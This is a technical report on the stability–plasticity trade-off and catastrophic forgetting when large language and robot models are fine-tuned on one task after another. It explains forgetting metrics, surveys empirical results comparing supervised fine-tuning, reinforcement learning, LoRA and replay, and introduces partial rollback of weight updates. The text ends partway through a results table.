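# Sequential fine-tuning of large pre-trained models: the stability–plasticity trade-off and partial rollback

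## What is the stability–plasticity dilemma, and how is it measured?

The stability–plasticity dilemma is the problem of building a learning system that takes in new material without losing what it already knows. *Stability* is how well the system keeps its existing abilities while it learns, and *plasticity* is how well it learns new ones. The problem predates modern AI and applies to brains as much as to machines. It now matters in practice because developers further train large, expensive language models for one purpose after another, and a model that has just improved at legal questions may have become worse at writing code.

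Most remedies try to prevent forgetting during training. *Partial rollback* instead undoes part of the change after training. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much retaining old abilities actually conflicts with learning new ones, and researchers often mean quite different things when they call this conflict a "trade-off".

### Training a model, and training it again

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its *weights* are the numbers in them that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights. In *pre-training*, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps, so that the network gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. *Fine-tuning* continues training from those weights on a much smaller dataset chosen for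 some purpose. The *base model* is the pre-trained model before the fine-tuning in question, with weights θ0, and the *update*, Δ, is the fine-tuned weights minus θ0. How far the weights move depends heavily on the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step.

*Sequential fine-tuning* means training one model on task 1, then on task 2, and so on, with no added protection for the earlier tasks. By the later tasks, the old data are often gone or too costly to train on again. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that without the old data, nothing in the current round of training preserves the old abilities.

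There are several ways to fine-tune. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce given example answers. For a prompt $x$ with example answer $y^*$, it lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the next token of the example, given the prompt and the example so far. *On-policy reinforcement learning* uses no example answers. The model writes its own attempts, a reward scores them (a program might mark a maths answer right or wrong), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. "On-policy" just means that the training text comes from the model in its current state.

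*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) requires the update to each large weight matrix to be a product of two small matrices. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA update of rank 8 trains 65,536. Developers can add *replay* to any of these methods, mixing examples of earlier tasks into training on the new one to protect what the model has already learned.

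The *output head* is the last layer of the network, which turns internal features into predictions. In a language model, these predictions are probabilities for every possible next token. If the head no longer fits the features beneath it, the model can produce wrong answers even where the features are still good. A forgetting score therefore depends on where in the model one measures, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*.

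### From brains to language models

Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical theories of the brain, named the dilemma in 1980, according to his encyclopedia article *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013). In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, Grossberg (1984) asked, "How are stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos achieved?" One of his examples was that an adult's sense of where to reach stays steady until an experimenter fits inverting prisms over the eyes, and then it adapts quickly. This raises the question of what keeps a memory that can change so fast from changing in response to every passing signal.

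Grossberg assumed that brains solve the stability–plasticity dilemma, and he proposed adaptive resonance theory to explain how. "Dilemma" therefore originally meant a problem to be solved, rather than a forced choice between stability and plasticity. Grossberg also did not think all forgetting was bad, since an adult has no use for the motor settings that suited an infant's body.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an alarming result from 1989. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small artificial network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. They fell to 1% after ten rounds and zero by round 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting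 one also forget the first, but gradually. French attributed the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. Learning the first sums gives the weights values that work for those sums. Learning the next ones changes those values, and nothing in the new training requires the weights to keep working for the old sums.

French's review also describes two early findings that suggest forgetting is not always complete or unavoidable. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network could often relearn very quickly what it had apparently lost, though later work found cases where the loss was more severe. McRae and Hetherington found that if they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, later learning in that domain no longer caused interference.

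Large pre-trained models still forget to some extent, although the result on regular domains gave some reason to hope they would not, since language is full of regularities. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) reported forgetting in models of 1 to 7 billion weights as they were trained on a series of instruction-following tasks. Within that range, the larger models forgot more, perhaps because their scores started higher and had more room to fall.

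Grossberg's terms have since become standard for language models, but "plasticity" has two meanings. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses it to mean whether a model that has already trained for a long time can still improve on new data within a fixed training budget. A model could lose this ability slowly over many tasks while each fine-tuning run still looked fine. This report uses "plasticity" in the narrower sense of how well a model learns its current task.

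### Two kinds of earlier ability

A fine-tuned model can lose knowledge and abilities the base model had, such as general knowledge, coding or refusing harmful requests, as well as what it learned from earlier tasks in the sequence. Shi and colleagues call the loss of general knowledge "vertical" forgetting and the loss along a sequence of updates "horizontal" forgetting. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found both, and the amount varied considerably with the type of task, the stage of training and the model.

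Abilities of the base model and abilities taught by an earlier task need different baselines. For an ability of the base model, the natural baseline is the base model's own score. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, take the fine-tuned model's average accuracy over nine categories of general ability, including code, mathematics, common sense and resistance to jailbreaks, and subtract the base model's average. A negative result is a net loss, but small rises in some categories can hide a large drop in another. For an ability taught by an earlier task, the baseline is the model's score just after training on that task, since the base model may never have had the ability.

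Joshi and colleagues tracked both kinds at once while training a model first on chemistry questions and then on choosing the right calls to software tools. One supervised run reached 64.26% on tool use and would have looked successful by that score alone, but the model had also lost much of its chemistry ability and some of its general ability.

### Scoring a sequence of tasks

With more than two tasks, researchers usually follow the method in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). After each stage of training, they test the model on every task, including those it has not trained on yet. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Here is a made-up example with three tasks, in percent correct.

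| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| After training on task 2 | 84 | 75 | 25 |
| After training on task 3 | 50 | 65 | 85 |

*Backward transfer* compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the model learned it. For $T$ tasks,

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,i} - a_{i,i}\right).$$

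In the example, task 1 fell from 80 to 50 and task 2 from 75 to 65, so backward transfer is ½(−30 − 10) = −20 points. People usually call a large negative value catastrophic forgetting. A positive value would mean that training on later tasks had, on average, improved performance on the earlier ones.

The *gain on a new task* compares the score just after training on a task with the score just before:

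$$\mathrm{Gain} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(a_{i,i} - a_{i-1,i}\right).$$

Task 2 rose from 30 to 75 and task 3 from 25 to 85, so the average gain is ½(45 + 60) = 52.5 points. The average leaves out task 1 because the table has no row for the base model. Kim and colleagues, who use this formula, call the result an "operational" forward transfer. The name can be confusing because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "forward transfer" to mean how well a model does on a task *before* training on it, compared with an untrained network.

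Backward transfer also leaves out intermediate scores, such as the rise from 80 to 84 on task 1 after training on task 2 in the example. *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (2026) uses an older measure of forgetting, which subtracts the model's current score on a task from its best score before the latest round of training. By that measure the losses are 84 − 50 = 34 and 75 − 65 = 10, an average of 22 instead of 20. The paper also measures failures of plasticity by "intransigence", which is the score that a model trained on all the tasks together would get on the newest task, minus the sequentially trained model's score. If joint training would reach 90 on task 3, intransigence is 5.

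Kim and colleagues point out that backward transfer and gain both contain the term $a_{i,i}$, with opposite signs. If the model had scored 85 instead of 75 just after learning task 2, and every other entry in the table had stayed the same, gain would rise to 57.5 and backward transfer would fall to −25, although the final scores would be identical. Some negative correlation between the two measures therefore follows from their definitions and is not, by itself, evidence of a trade-off.

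The other caution is that joint training may outperform sequential training for reasons besides forgetting and lost plasticity. Researchers commonly treat sequential training as the lower bound on performance and joint training as the upper bound, and attribute the whole gap to those two causes. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on image models in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*. They saved a copy of the network after every stage and fitted one simple classifier on the features of all the copies together, so that no learned feature could disappear. The combination still did worse than a network that trained at each stage on all the data so far. They attribute the remaining gap to seeing examples from different stages together, which helps a network find features that serve several tasks. If the same holds for language models, measures like intransigence will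 overstate the loss of plasticity.

### Three claims behind one word

"Trade-off" can mean that learning a new task lowers scores on earlier ones, that training runs which learn more also forget more, or that no method can improve either stability or plasticity without harming the other. These are separate claims, so evidence against one does not necessarily refute the others.

A model can learn new tasks without lowering its scores on earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method stores some old examples and corrects any proposed change to the weights that would raise the error on them. On a sequence of 20 tasks with rotated handwritten digits, it ended with backward transfer of +5 points after a single pass through the data. Old scores did fall under plain sequential training, where the same network without that protection had backward transfer of −8 points after one pass per task and −40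 after five.

Comparing training runs can show whether those that learn more also forget more. Two runs that learn about the same amount but forget very different amounts make an informative comparison, and a run that learns more and forgets less than another is even more informative. Joshi and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-weight model on tool use with two settings of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each update to the weights). The model trained with the gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on general abilities, which suggests that much of the forgetting in the more aggressive run came with almost no extra learning.

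Whether this claim holds can also depend on the measure. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed in one pre-training setting. The models that learned new tasks best also tended to score higher on old benchmarks after fine-tuning, but some of them had dropped further from their starting scores. Those models were less stable as measured by the drop, though a user who wanted the better model on the old benchmarks might still have picked them.

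The claim that no method can improve one side without harming the other is about what is possible. The limit is called the *trade-off frontier*, which is the best new-task performance a method can reach at each level of old-task performance. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both tasks and better on at least one.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) calls the trade-off fundamental and argues from two extremes. A model learns the most when training changes many weights by a lot for a long time, and it forgets nothing when its weights stay fixed. These extremes don't show how much forgetting a *useful* amount of learning requires. But the paper also reports a method that learned more and forgot less than either full fine-tuning or LoRA, across a range of settings for each. The method adds a large bank of memory entries to the model and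 updates only those that the new data use in a distinctive way.

A result like that shows that the older methods' frontier was not the limit, but a limit may still exist. Ruling one out would require a single model that matches the best achievable scores on the old and new tasks at the same time. Joint training offers a partial check. If one network trained on all the tasks together does as well on each as a network trained on that task alone, then it has room for all of them, and the conflict comes from learning them in sequence.

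### What a partial rollback is

A partial rollback moves fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards an earlier saved version. In its simplest form the new weights are

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \alpha\Delta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

where α is the *retained share*, the fraction of the update that one keeps. At α = 1 this is the fine-tuned model and at α = 0 it is the base model. If a weight was 0.50 in the base model and fine-tuning moved it to 0.58, keeping three quarters of the update puts it at 0.56. A *uniform rollback* applies one α to the whole update. A *selective rollback* undoes some parts of the update and keeps others, for instance by treating different layers differently. The uniform version needs no further training, only a saved copy of the earlier weights and some way of choosing α. Why old abilities should come back faster than the new one fades is a separate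 question, and the formula by itself gives no reason to expect it.

Rolling back a model trained on a sequence of tasks also requires choosing which saved version to move towards. Returning fully to the original pre-trained model would remove what the model learned from every task, including task 1. Rolling back only the most recent update moves the model towards its state after the previous task, with whatever abilities it still had then. The original model is therefore the wrong target for recovering task 1 after training on task 3, though it may be the right one for recovering general abilities lost during fine-tuning.

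## How much do large models forget when fine-tuned on one task after another?

Measured forgetting ranges from almost nothing to nearly everything the model had learned. Two robotics papers from 2026 show both extremes on one family of simulated tasks. In one, large pre-trained models learned from recorded demonstrations and their success rates on earlier tasks fell by 70 to 75 percentage points, while in the other, the models learned from their own scored attempts and the drop was 0.3 points. Heavy forgetting also tends to accompany large weight changes, narrow training data and no replay of earlier data. These causes are harder to separate for language models, partly because most of the evidence comes from single rounds of fine-tuning.

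### Language models after one round of training

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 fine-tuned models with the versions their developers had started from. Using 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, they counted the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. An average score can hide these losses because gains on other questions offset them. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to follow instructions, 10.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 11.4% went from wrong to right, so its average score barely changed.

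Some of these flips are luck, since a model that guesses will sometimes pick the right option. For questions with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues subtract

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}\right),$$

where $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$ are the model's accuracy before and after training. The first factor estimates how many questions the model had guessed correctly, and the second is the share it later got wrong. A model that scores 70% both times on four-option questions would show 3% forgetting from luck alone.

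With this correction, most models had forgotten the answers to between 2.5% and 15% of the questions. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, forgot the least, at 1.3%. It also gained 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training hardly changed it. The mathematics model OpenMath2 8B forgot the most, at 28.8%. Harmon and colleagues estimate that its starting model really knew the answers to only 54.5% of the questions, so more than half of that knowledge no longer showed up in the test.

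Narrow training data seems to increase forgetting. A 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model lost 17.7% after further training on programming problems, while OpenThinker3, which is the same size but was trained on a broader mix of data, lost 8.4%. Part of the programming model's loss may come from how it formatted its answers. Some models put the answer inside Python code, or gave a number where the test required a letter. A similar problem may have affected OpenMath2, which lost 17.1% of the mathematics questions and gained only 6.9%, even though it had just been trained on mathematics.

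In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, separately on each of seven tasks with the same settings. They then tested the 14 resulting models on nine benchmarks from other areas. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points, 55 rose by at least 3 points, and 41 changed by less than 3 points. All but one of the 14 models had at least one score that fell by 3 points or more.

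Most of the 30 drops were mild, with 19 between 3 and 10 points. Seven were between 10 and 20 points, and three were between 20 and 40. In the remaining case, Qwen3.5-4B's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

Abro and Tahir also checked whether some of the models still refused harmful requests, although none of the training data concerned safety. The refusal rate fell in four of the six runs they tested and rose in the other two. The largest drop, 15 points, came in a run that fine-tuned the model on pronoun puzzles. A developer doing the same would have little reason to expect a drop in refusals and might not test for it.

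### Do larger models forget less?

Early studies disagreed on whether larger models forget less. According to Harmon and colleagues, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer reported in 2022 that among pre-trained networks of up to about 100 million weights, larger ones forgot less. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* found in 2023 that among language models of up to 7 billion weights, larger ones forgot more.

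In the newer comparison, larger models mostly forgot less. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 forgot the answers to 8.5% of the questions, and the 32-billion-weight version forgot 6.7%. The larger model had also answered more questions correctly before tuning. As a share of those correct answers, forgetting fell from about 17% in the smaller model to about 9% in the larger one, so the difference is unlikely to come only from their starting points. In the s1.1 series of Qwen models, fine-tuned on a small set of worked reasoning examples, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion weights to 3.9% at 32 billion. After further pre-training on code, forgetting showed no steady trend with size.

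These results make it hard to argue that forgetting generally gets worse as language models grow. They don't directly overturn the 2023 finding, because that study trained its models on a series of tasks, while Harmon and colleagues mostly compared the start and end of one stage.

### Maths, then medicine, then code

In *TRACE*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained five open language models on mathematics, then medicine, then code. They compared full fine-tuning, where every weight could change at every stage, with joint training and with LoRA on the same sequence. Here are the final scores for two of the models, in percent.

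| Model and test | Sequential, all weights | Joint, all weights | Sequential LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, maths | 12.6 | 23.3 | 41.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, medicine | 46.7 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, code | 23.2 | 28.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maths | 26.0 | 38.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, medicine | 65.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, code | 32.9 | 34.8 | 45.7 |

Forgetting may not fully explain the sequential model's low maths score, even though maths came first in the sequence. Joint training, in which no subject comes first, also did badly at maths. The sequential model also scored far lower on code than the LoRA version, although code came last and no later stage could have overwritten it. Something about updating all the weights on these datasets seems to have harmed the models whatever the order. Han and colleagues report neither the base models' scores nor the scores after each stage,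 so one can't calculate backward transfer or tell how much of the low maths score comes from forgetting during later stages.

The gap between joint and sequential training is a better guide to the effect of order. Joint training scored higher by an average of 8.9 points across the three subjects for LLaMA3-8B, 5.3 for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.7 for Qwen3-32B. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, sequential training scored slightly higher.

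Forgetting also depends on which tasks come later. When Han and colleagues added a second mathematics dataset and a legal one to the sequence for LLaMA3-8B, the sequential model scored 27.3% on the original maths test, against 17.9% for joint training, probably because the second maths dataset reinforced what the model had learned from the first. The sequence had no task related to medicine, where the sequential model scored 31.0%, against 53.1% for joint training.

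LoRA did better than full sequential training in most of these comparisons. The exceptions include Qwen3-32B, which scored 49.8% on medicine after the LoRA sequence and 67.4% after the full one.

### Robot models that learn from demonstrations

Robot models offer cleaner tests of sequential training because researchers can measure success on each task after every stage. These *vision-language-action* models take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark for them, with several sets of tasks such as picking up an object and putting it in a basket.

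*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained two such models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on ten tasks in a row from expert demonstrations. The paper measures forgetting as the drop in a task's success rate since the model learned it, averaged over all the later stages and then over tasks. On the LIBERO-Object tasks, plain sequential training gave losses of 0.696 for Pi0 and 0.752 for GR00T, or about 70 and 75 percentage points. (A short spell of further training on an old task quickly restored much of the lost skill.)

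Replaying 1,000 stored samples from each earlier task, about 20% of the original data, almost eliminated the losses, bringing them to −0.007 and 0.004. The models still learned the new tasks about as well. GR00T's success rate was 96.4% without replay and 96.2% with it. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks reduced the losses much less, leaving them at 0.608 and 0.766.

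The paper's title therefore refers to resistance to forgetting when replay is used. This resistance is still useful, since the pre-trained models needed much less replay than small models without pre-training. With 100 stored samples per task, the pre-trained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points, while the small models lost 40 to 50. With only ten samples per task, all of the models forgot heavily.

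The same experiments isolated the effect of pre-training by comparing three versions of Pi0 with the same architecture. With 1,000 stored samples per task, even the version that started from random weights forgot nothing on average, but it didn't learn the tasks very well, with an average success rate of 65.5%. The version with full pre-training reached 86.3%, and one pre-trained on images and text but no robot data reached 89.9%. Pre-training therefore mainly improved learning when there was plenty of replay, and its effect on forgetting appeared when replay was scarce.

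### Robot models that learn from their own attempts

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found almost no forgetting without replay. They trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model on one task after another, using LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning with a reward based only on whether the robot succeeded. On the libero-spatial tasks, the model's average success rate rose from about 57% before training to 81.2%, and it lost only 0.3 percentage points on earlier tasks. Joint training on all the tasks at once reached 85.8%.

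Hu and colleagues closed the remaining gap of 4.6 points by doubling the number of training episodes on the weakest task, so learning in sequence doesn't seem to have caused it. Three other task orders gave similar results, with final success between 79.8% and 81.2% and losses of at most 1.6 points. Retention also stayed high in a 30-task sequence. On tasks neither model had trained on, the sequentially trained model succeeded 57.1% of the time and the jointly trained one 51.2%.

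They then changed one ingredient at a time on the libero-spatial tasks.

| Training | Final success on trained tasks (%) | Loss on earlier tasks (points) | Success on untrained tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, LoRA, reinforcement learning | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small model with 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
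| All weights updated, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The supervised result agrees well with the losses of 70 to 75 points in the demonstration study, so the two papers conflict much less than they seem to. LoRA and a large pre-trained model were not enough to prevent forgetting under supervised training.

The small model's loss of 11.4 points looks modest because its final success rate was far below its initial one, leaving it little to forget. It was also pre-trained to roughly the same initial performance as the large model, so the comparison shows the effect of a much smaller network more than the effect of removing pre-training. Hu and colleagues suggest that a larger network has more directions in which its weights can move without disturbing old abilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated the pre-training tasks' sensitivity to the changes required by the new task at 0.02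 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

The run without LoRA also ended well below its starting point, which suggests that training had broken down more generally. Hu and colleagues raised LoRA's rank from 32 to 512, which made its updates about as complex on average as those of full fine-tuning, but forgetting stayed at 0.6 points. They attribute the difference to how evenly the layers changed, because full fine-tuning altered a few layers in far more complex ways than the rest. But by one measure of total size, the full update was also about ten times as large as the rank-512 one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether unevenness or size caused the greater forgetting. This matters for rollback, because shrinking an update doesn't make it more even.

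### Why might on-policy training forget less?

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answer even if the model would almost never have written it. On-policy reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already produces occasionally, so when there are many good answers, it tends to settle on ones that were already fairly likely.

Suppose a base model answers a question in one correct way 30% of the time and in another correct way 2% of the time, and is wrong the remaining 68%. The smallest change that makes it always right keeps the two good answers in proportion, at about 94% and 6%. A supervised dataset that contains only the rarer answer would instead push that one towards 100%. The usual measure of such a change is the *KL divergence*,

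$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the base model's probability for each answer $y$, and $\pi$ the fine-tuned model's. It is 1.1 for the first change and 3.9 for the second, although both make the model right every time. The hypothesis is that the larger shift is more likely to disturb what the model does elsewhere.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they used the same prompts for both methods and trained dozens of models with different settings to find the best trade-offs each method could achieve between learning the new task and retaining earlier abilities. As performance on the new task improved,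 scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly level under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores sharply even for small gains on the new task.

The size of the shift on the *new* task, measured by KL divergence with the two models swapped, predicted forgetting quite well. A simple curve fitted to the results accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small image network that could be trained to completion many times.

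This correlation could have other causes, but two further experiments make the explanation more convincing. In the image network, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which set of correct labels would change the model's predictions least, and used those labels for supervised training. The resulting model forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. They also trained a supervised model on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and it matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from which answers the model learns to give, and supervised training can share it if its examples are close to outputs the model was already likely to produce.

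This fits a later comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), in which two models were trained on worked solutions by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B forgot across a much wider range of tests than Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as the teacher, so the solutions were presumably closer to its own output. The supervised Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on a set of difficult science questions outside its training. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) reviews the recent evidence and also concludes that reinforcement learning often preserves old abilities better for similar performance on the new task. It gives training on the model's own text as an important reason.

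### When on-policy training still forgets

Other results show more forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because they used old datasets that the models might have seen in pre-training, or tasks that were very similar to one another. They built a sequence of five tasks released between May and October 2025, including medical images, navigation and financial charts. Vision-language models trained on this sequence forgot heavily, whether they were trained by reinforcement learning or on example answers.

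They also tried the usual penalty for moving too far from the previous model, calculated on prompts from the new task. It didn't reduce forgetting, and it made the model worse at learning. Their explanation is that a model can stay close to its old behaviour on new prompts while drifting on old ones. They prove that the change in expected reward on the old task is at most

$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

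where $B$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token *on the old task*. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a related bound for small supervised updates, also in terms of old-task prompts.

The bound by Luo and colleagues is loose for long answers. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers can be 1,000 tokens long, an average divergence of only 0.001 per token still allows a drop of about 0.71. But the bound helps explain why the shift on a new task can predict forgetting well in one experiment and poorly in another. The shift on the new task approximates the shift on old tasks when the new and old prompts are similar enough.

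Even a good measure of how far a model's outputs have moved may not be enough to predict how much it forgets. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment with two models, one trained with supervision and the other on its own text under a teacher's guidance. Both moved almost exactly the same distance from their starting point, by a measure other than KL divergence, but the first retained 83% of its earlier performance and the second 95%.

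The most direct challenge comes from *distillation*, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Researchers can train on the student's own text or on text from elsewhere while keeping the rest of the training the same. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared the two and found that using the student's own text gave no protection against forgetting. At the same learning rate, students trained on other text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. The learning rate had a much larger effect. With one common training objective, lowering it removed most of the forgetting while performance on the new task stayed about the same.

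That result makes it risky to credit on-policy training in any comparison that uses only one learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues varied their settings widely, so this objection is weaker against their results. Distillation also differs from reinforcement learning in a way that could matter here. It trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on every token, even where the student's answer was already fine, while a reward for correct answers doesn't require the student to change how it reaches them.

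## Does learning more mean forgetting more?

Within one training method, learning more usually means forgetting more. The link is much weaker when comparing different methods, or the same network with different parts trained. In one experiment, two models learned a new skill equally well, but one retained nearly three times as much of what it had learned before as the other. The strength of the link also depends on whether one tests the model's answers or its internal features.

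### A tight link within one method

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) compared fine-tuning runs that trained different numbers of weights on instruction data or news. Forgetting increased almost linearly as loss on the new data (the prediction error that training reduces) fell, however many weights were trained. The paper calls this a pessimistic picture, because stopping early or training fewer weights reduces forgetting only by making the model learn less from the new data.

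The same pattern appears across concepts within a single model. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) found that the concepts a model learned most strongly were also the ones it later forgot most strongly. Some of this is expected, because a model can forget more of a concept when it has learned more of it.

Forgetting doesn't always increase in proportion to learning. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varied how much an image network changed its internal features during training. Up to a point, allowing more change made the network learn much better with little extra forgetting, but beyond that point forgetting grew. Making the network larger did not remove the trade-off. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that a moderate amount of forgetting made learning more efficient in several kinds of network, so the run that forgets least may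 not learn best.

A tight link between learning and forgetting within one method is weak evidence about other methods. Suppose method A loses two points on old tasks for every point it gains on a new one, and method B loses half a point. Within each method, learning more always means forgetting more. But a run of B that gains 20 points loses only 10, while a run of A that gains 10 points loses 20.

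In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, the sparse memory method had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA. When that method updated the memory entries the model used most often on the new data, instead of those most distinctive to that data, the model learned about as much but forgot more.

### The link depends on where one measures

Kim and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story or what a bank customer wants. At each stage, the model had to choose among all the categories it had seen so far. They calculated backward transfer and the gain on new tasks from three kinds of score:

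- **The trained head.** This is the output head that trained along with the rest of the network, so its score reflects the answers the model actually gives.
- **A fresh probe.** Kim and colleagues froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on its features. The score reflects what a new classifier can recover from them.
- **A diagnostic without a classifier.** They grouped the features into clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the true categories. The score reflects how cleanly the features separate the categories.

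The three scores differed widely in how much forgetting they measured. In text-generating models under plain sequential training, backward transfer averaged about −87 points at the trained head. With a fresh probe, it was close to zero for most models and methods. The cluster-based values fell in between.

Their results on the trade-off also differed. A correlation near −1 would mean that the runs with the largest gains almost always had the worst backward transfer.

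| Where the scores came from | Average correlation between stability and plasticity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained head | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.43 |
| Fresh probe | −0.19 | −0.62 to 0.65 |
| Clusters, no classifier | −0.74 | −0.93 to −0.43 |

The average for the trained head combines opposite results from two types of model. The correlation was positive (0.14 to 0.43) in the four encoder models, which turn text into features but don't generate it, and negative (−0.36 to −0.52) in the six text-generating models. The encoders' correlations also became negative when the test specified which task each question came from.

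The cluster correlation was negative in all 150 configurations, but these came from ten models, each analysed with five clustering algorithms and three scoring rules, so they are far from 150 independent results. Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler diagnostic that assigns each example to the category with the nearest average features. It gave a correlation of −0.87 on 27 further combinations of model, dataset and method.

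Some of the negative correlation comes from the term that the two measures share with opposite signs, and a simple calculation suggests how much this could matter. If the scores before learning, just after learning and at the end of the sequence were unrelated random numbers with the same variance σ², the correlation would be

$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{2\sigma^2}} = -\frac{1}{2}.$$

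This is only a rough yardstick, because real scores aren't random numbers. The cluster correlations for the text-generating models, between −0.70 and −0.93, are well beyond it, but several for the encoders are close to −0.5 and provide much weaker evidence of a real trade-off. Kim and colleagues treat the pattern as a comparison between the three kinds of score, not as proof of a universal trade-off.

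Even when learning and forgetting are strongly correlated, a method can learn more and forget less. One study compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in Llama-3.2-1B on a set of banking questions. By the cluster diagnostic, LoRA lost 1.9 points and gained 2.7, while full fine-tuning lost 3.7 and gained 6.1. The researchers concluded that LoRA had traded plasticity for stability. But a replay method called CLSER, which also pulls the model towards slowly changing averages of its past versions, beat both, losing 1.0 point and gaining 16.9. By the nearest-average diagnostic, however, full fine-tuning lost less than LoRA and gained slightly more, while CLSER lost the most.

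Evidence from larger models also weakens the case for a strict link between learning and forgetting. In plain sequential training of models with up to 8 billion weights, larger models had more stable features and forgot less, while their gains on new tasks differed little from those of smaller models.

### Retraining only the output head

The gap between the model's answers and its features suggests that much of the measured forgetting happens in the output head. To test this, Kim and colleagues froze the rest of the network after sequential training and retrained only the head. They tested three small text-generating models on all five groups of tasks. Joint training, their reference point, reached an average accuracy of 96.4%.

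| Sequential training method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with retrained head (%) | Share of gap to joint training closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 11.1 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
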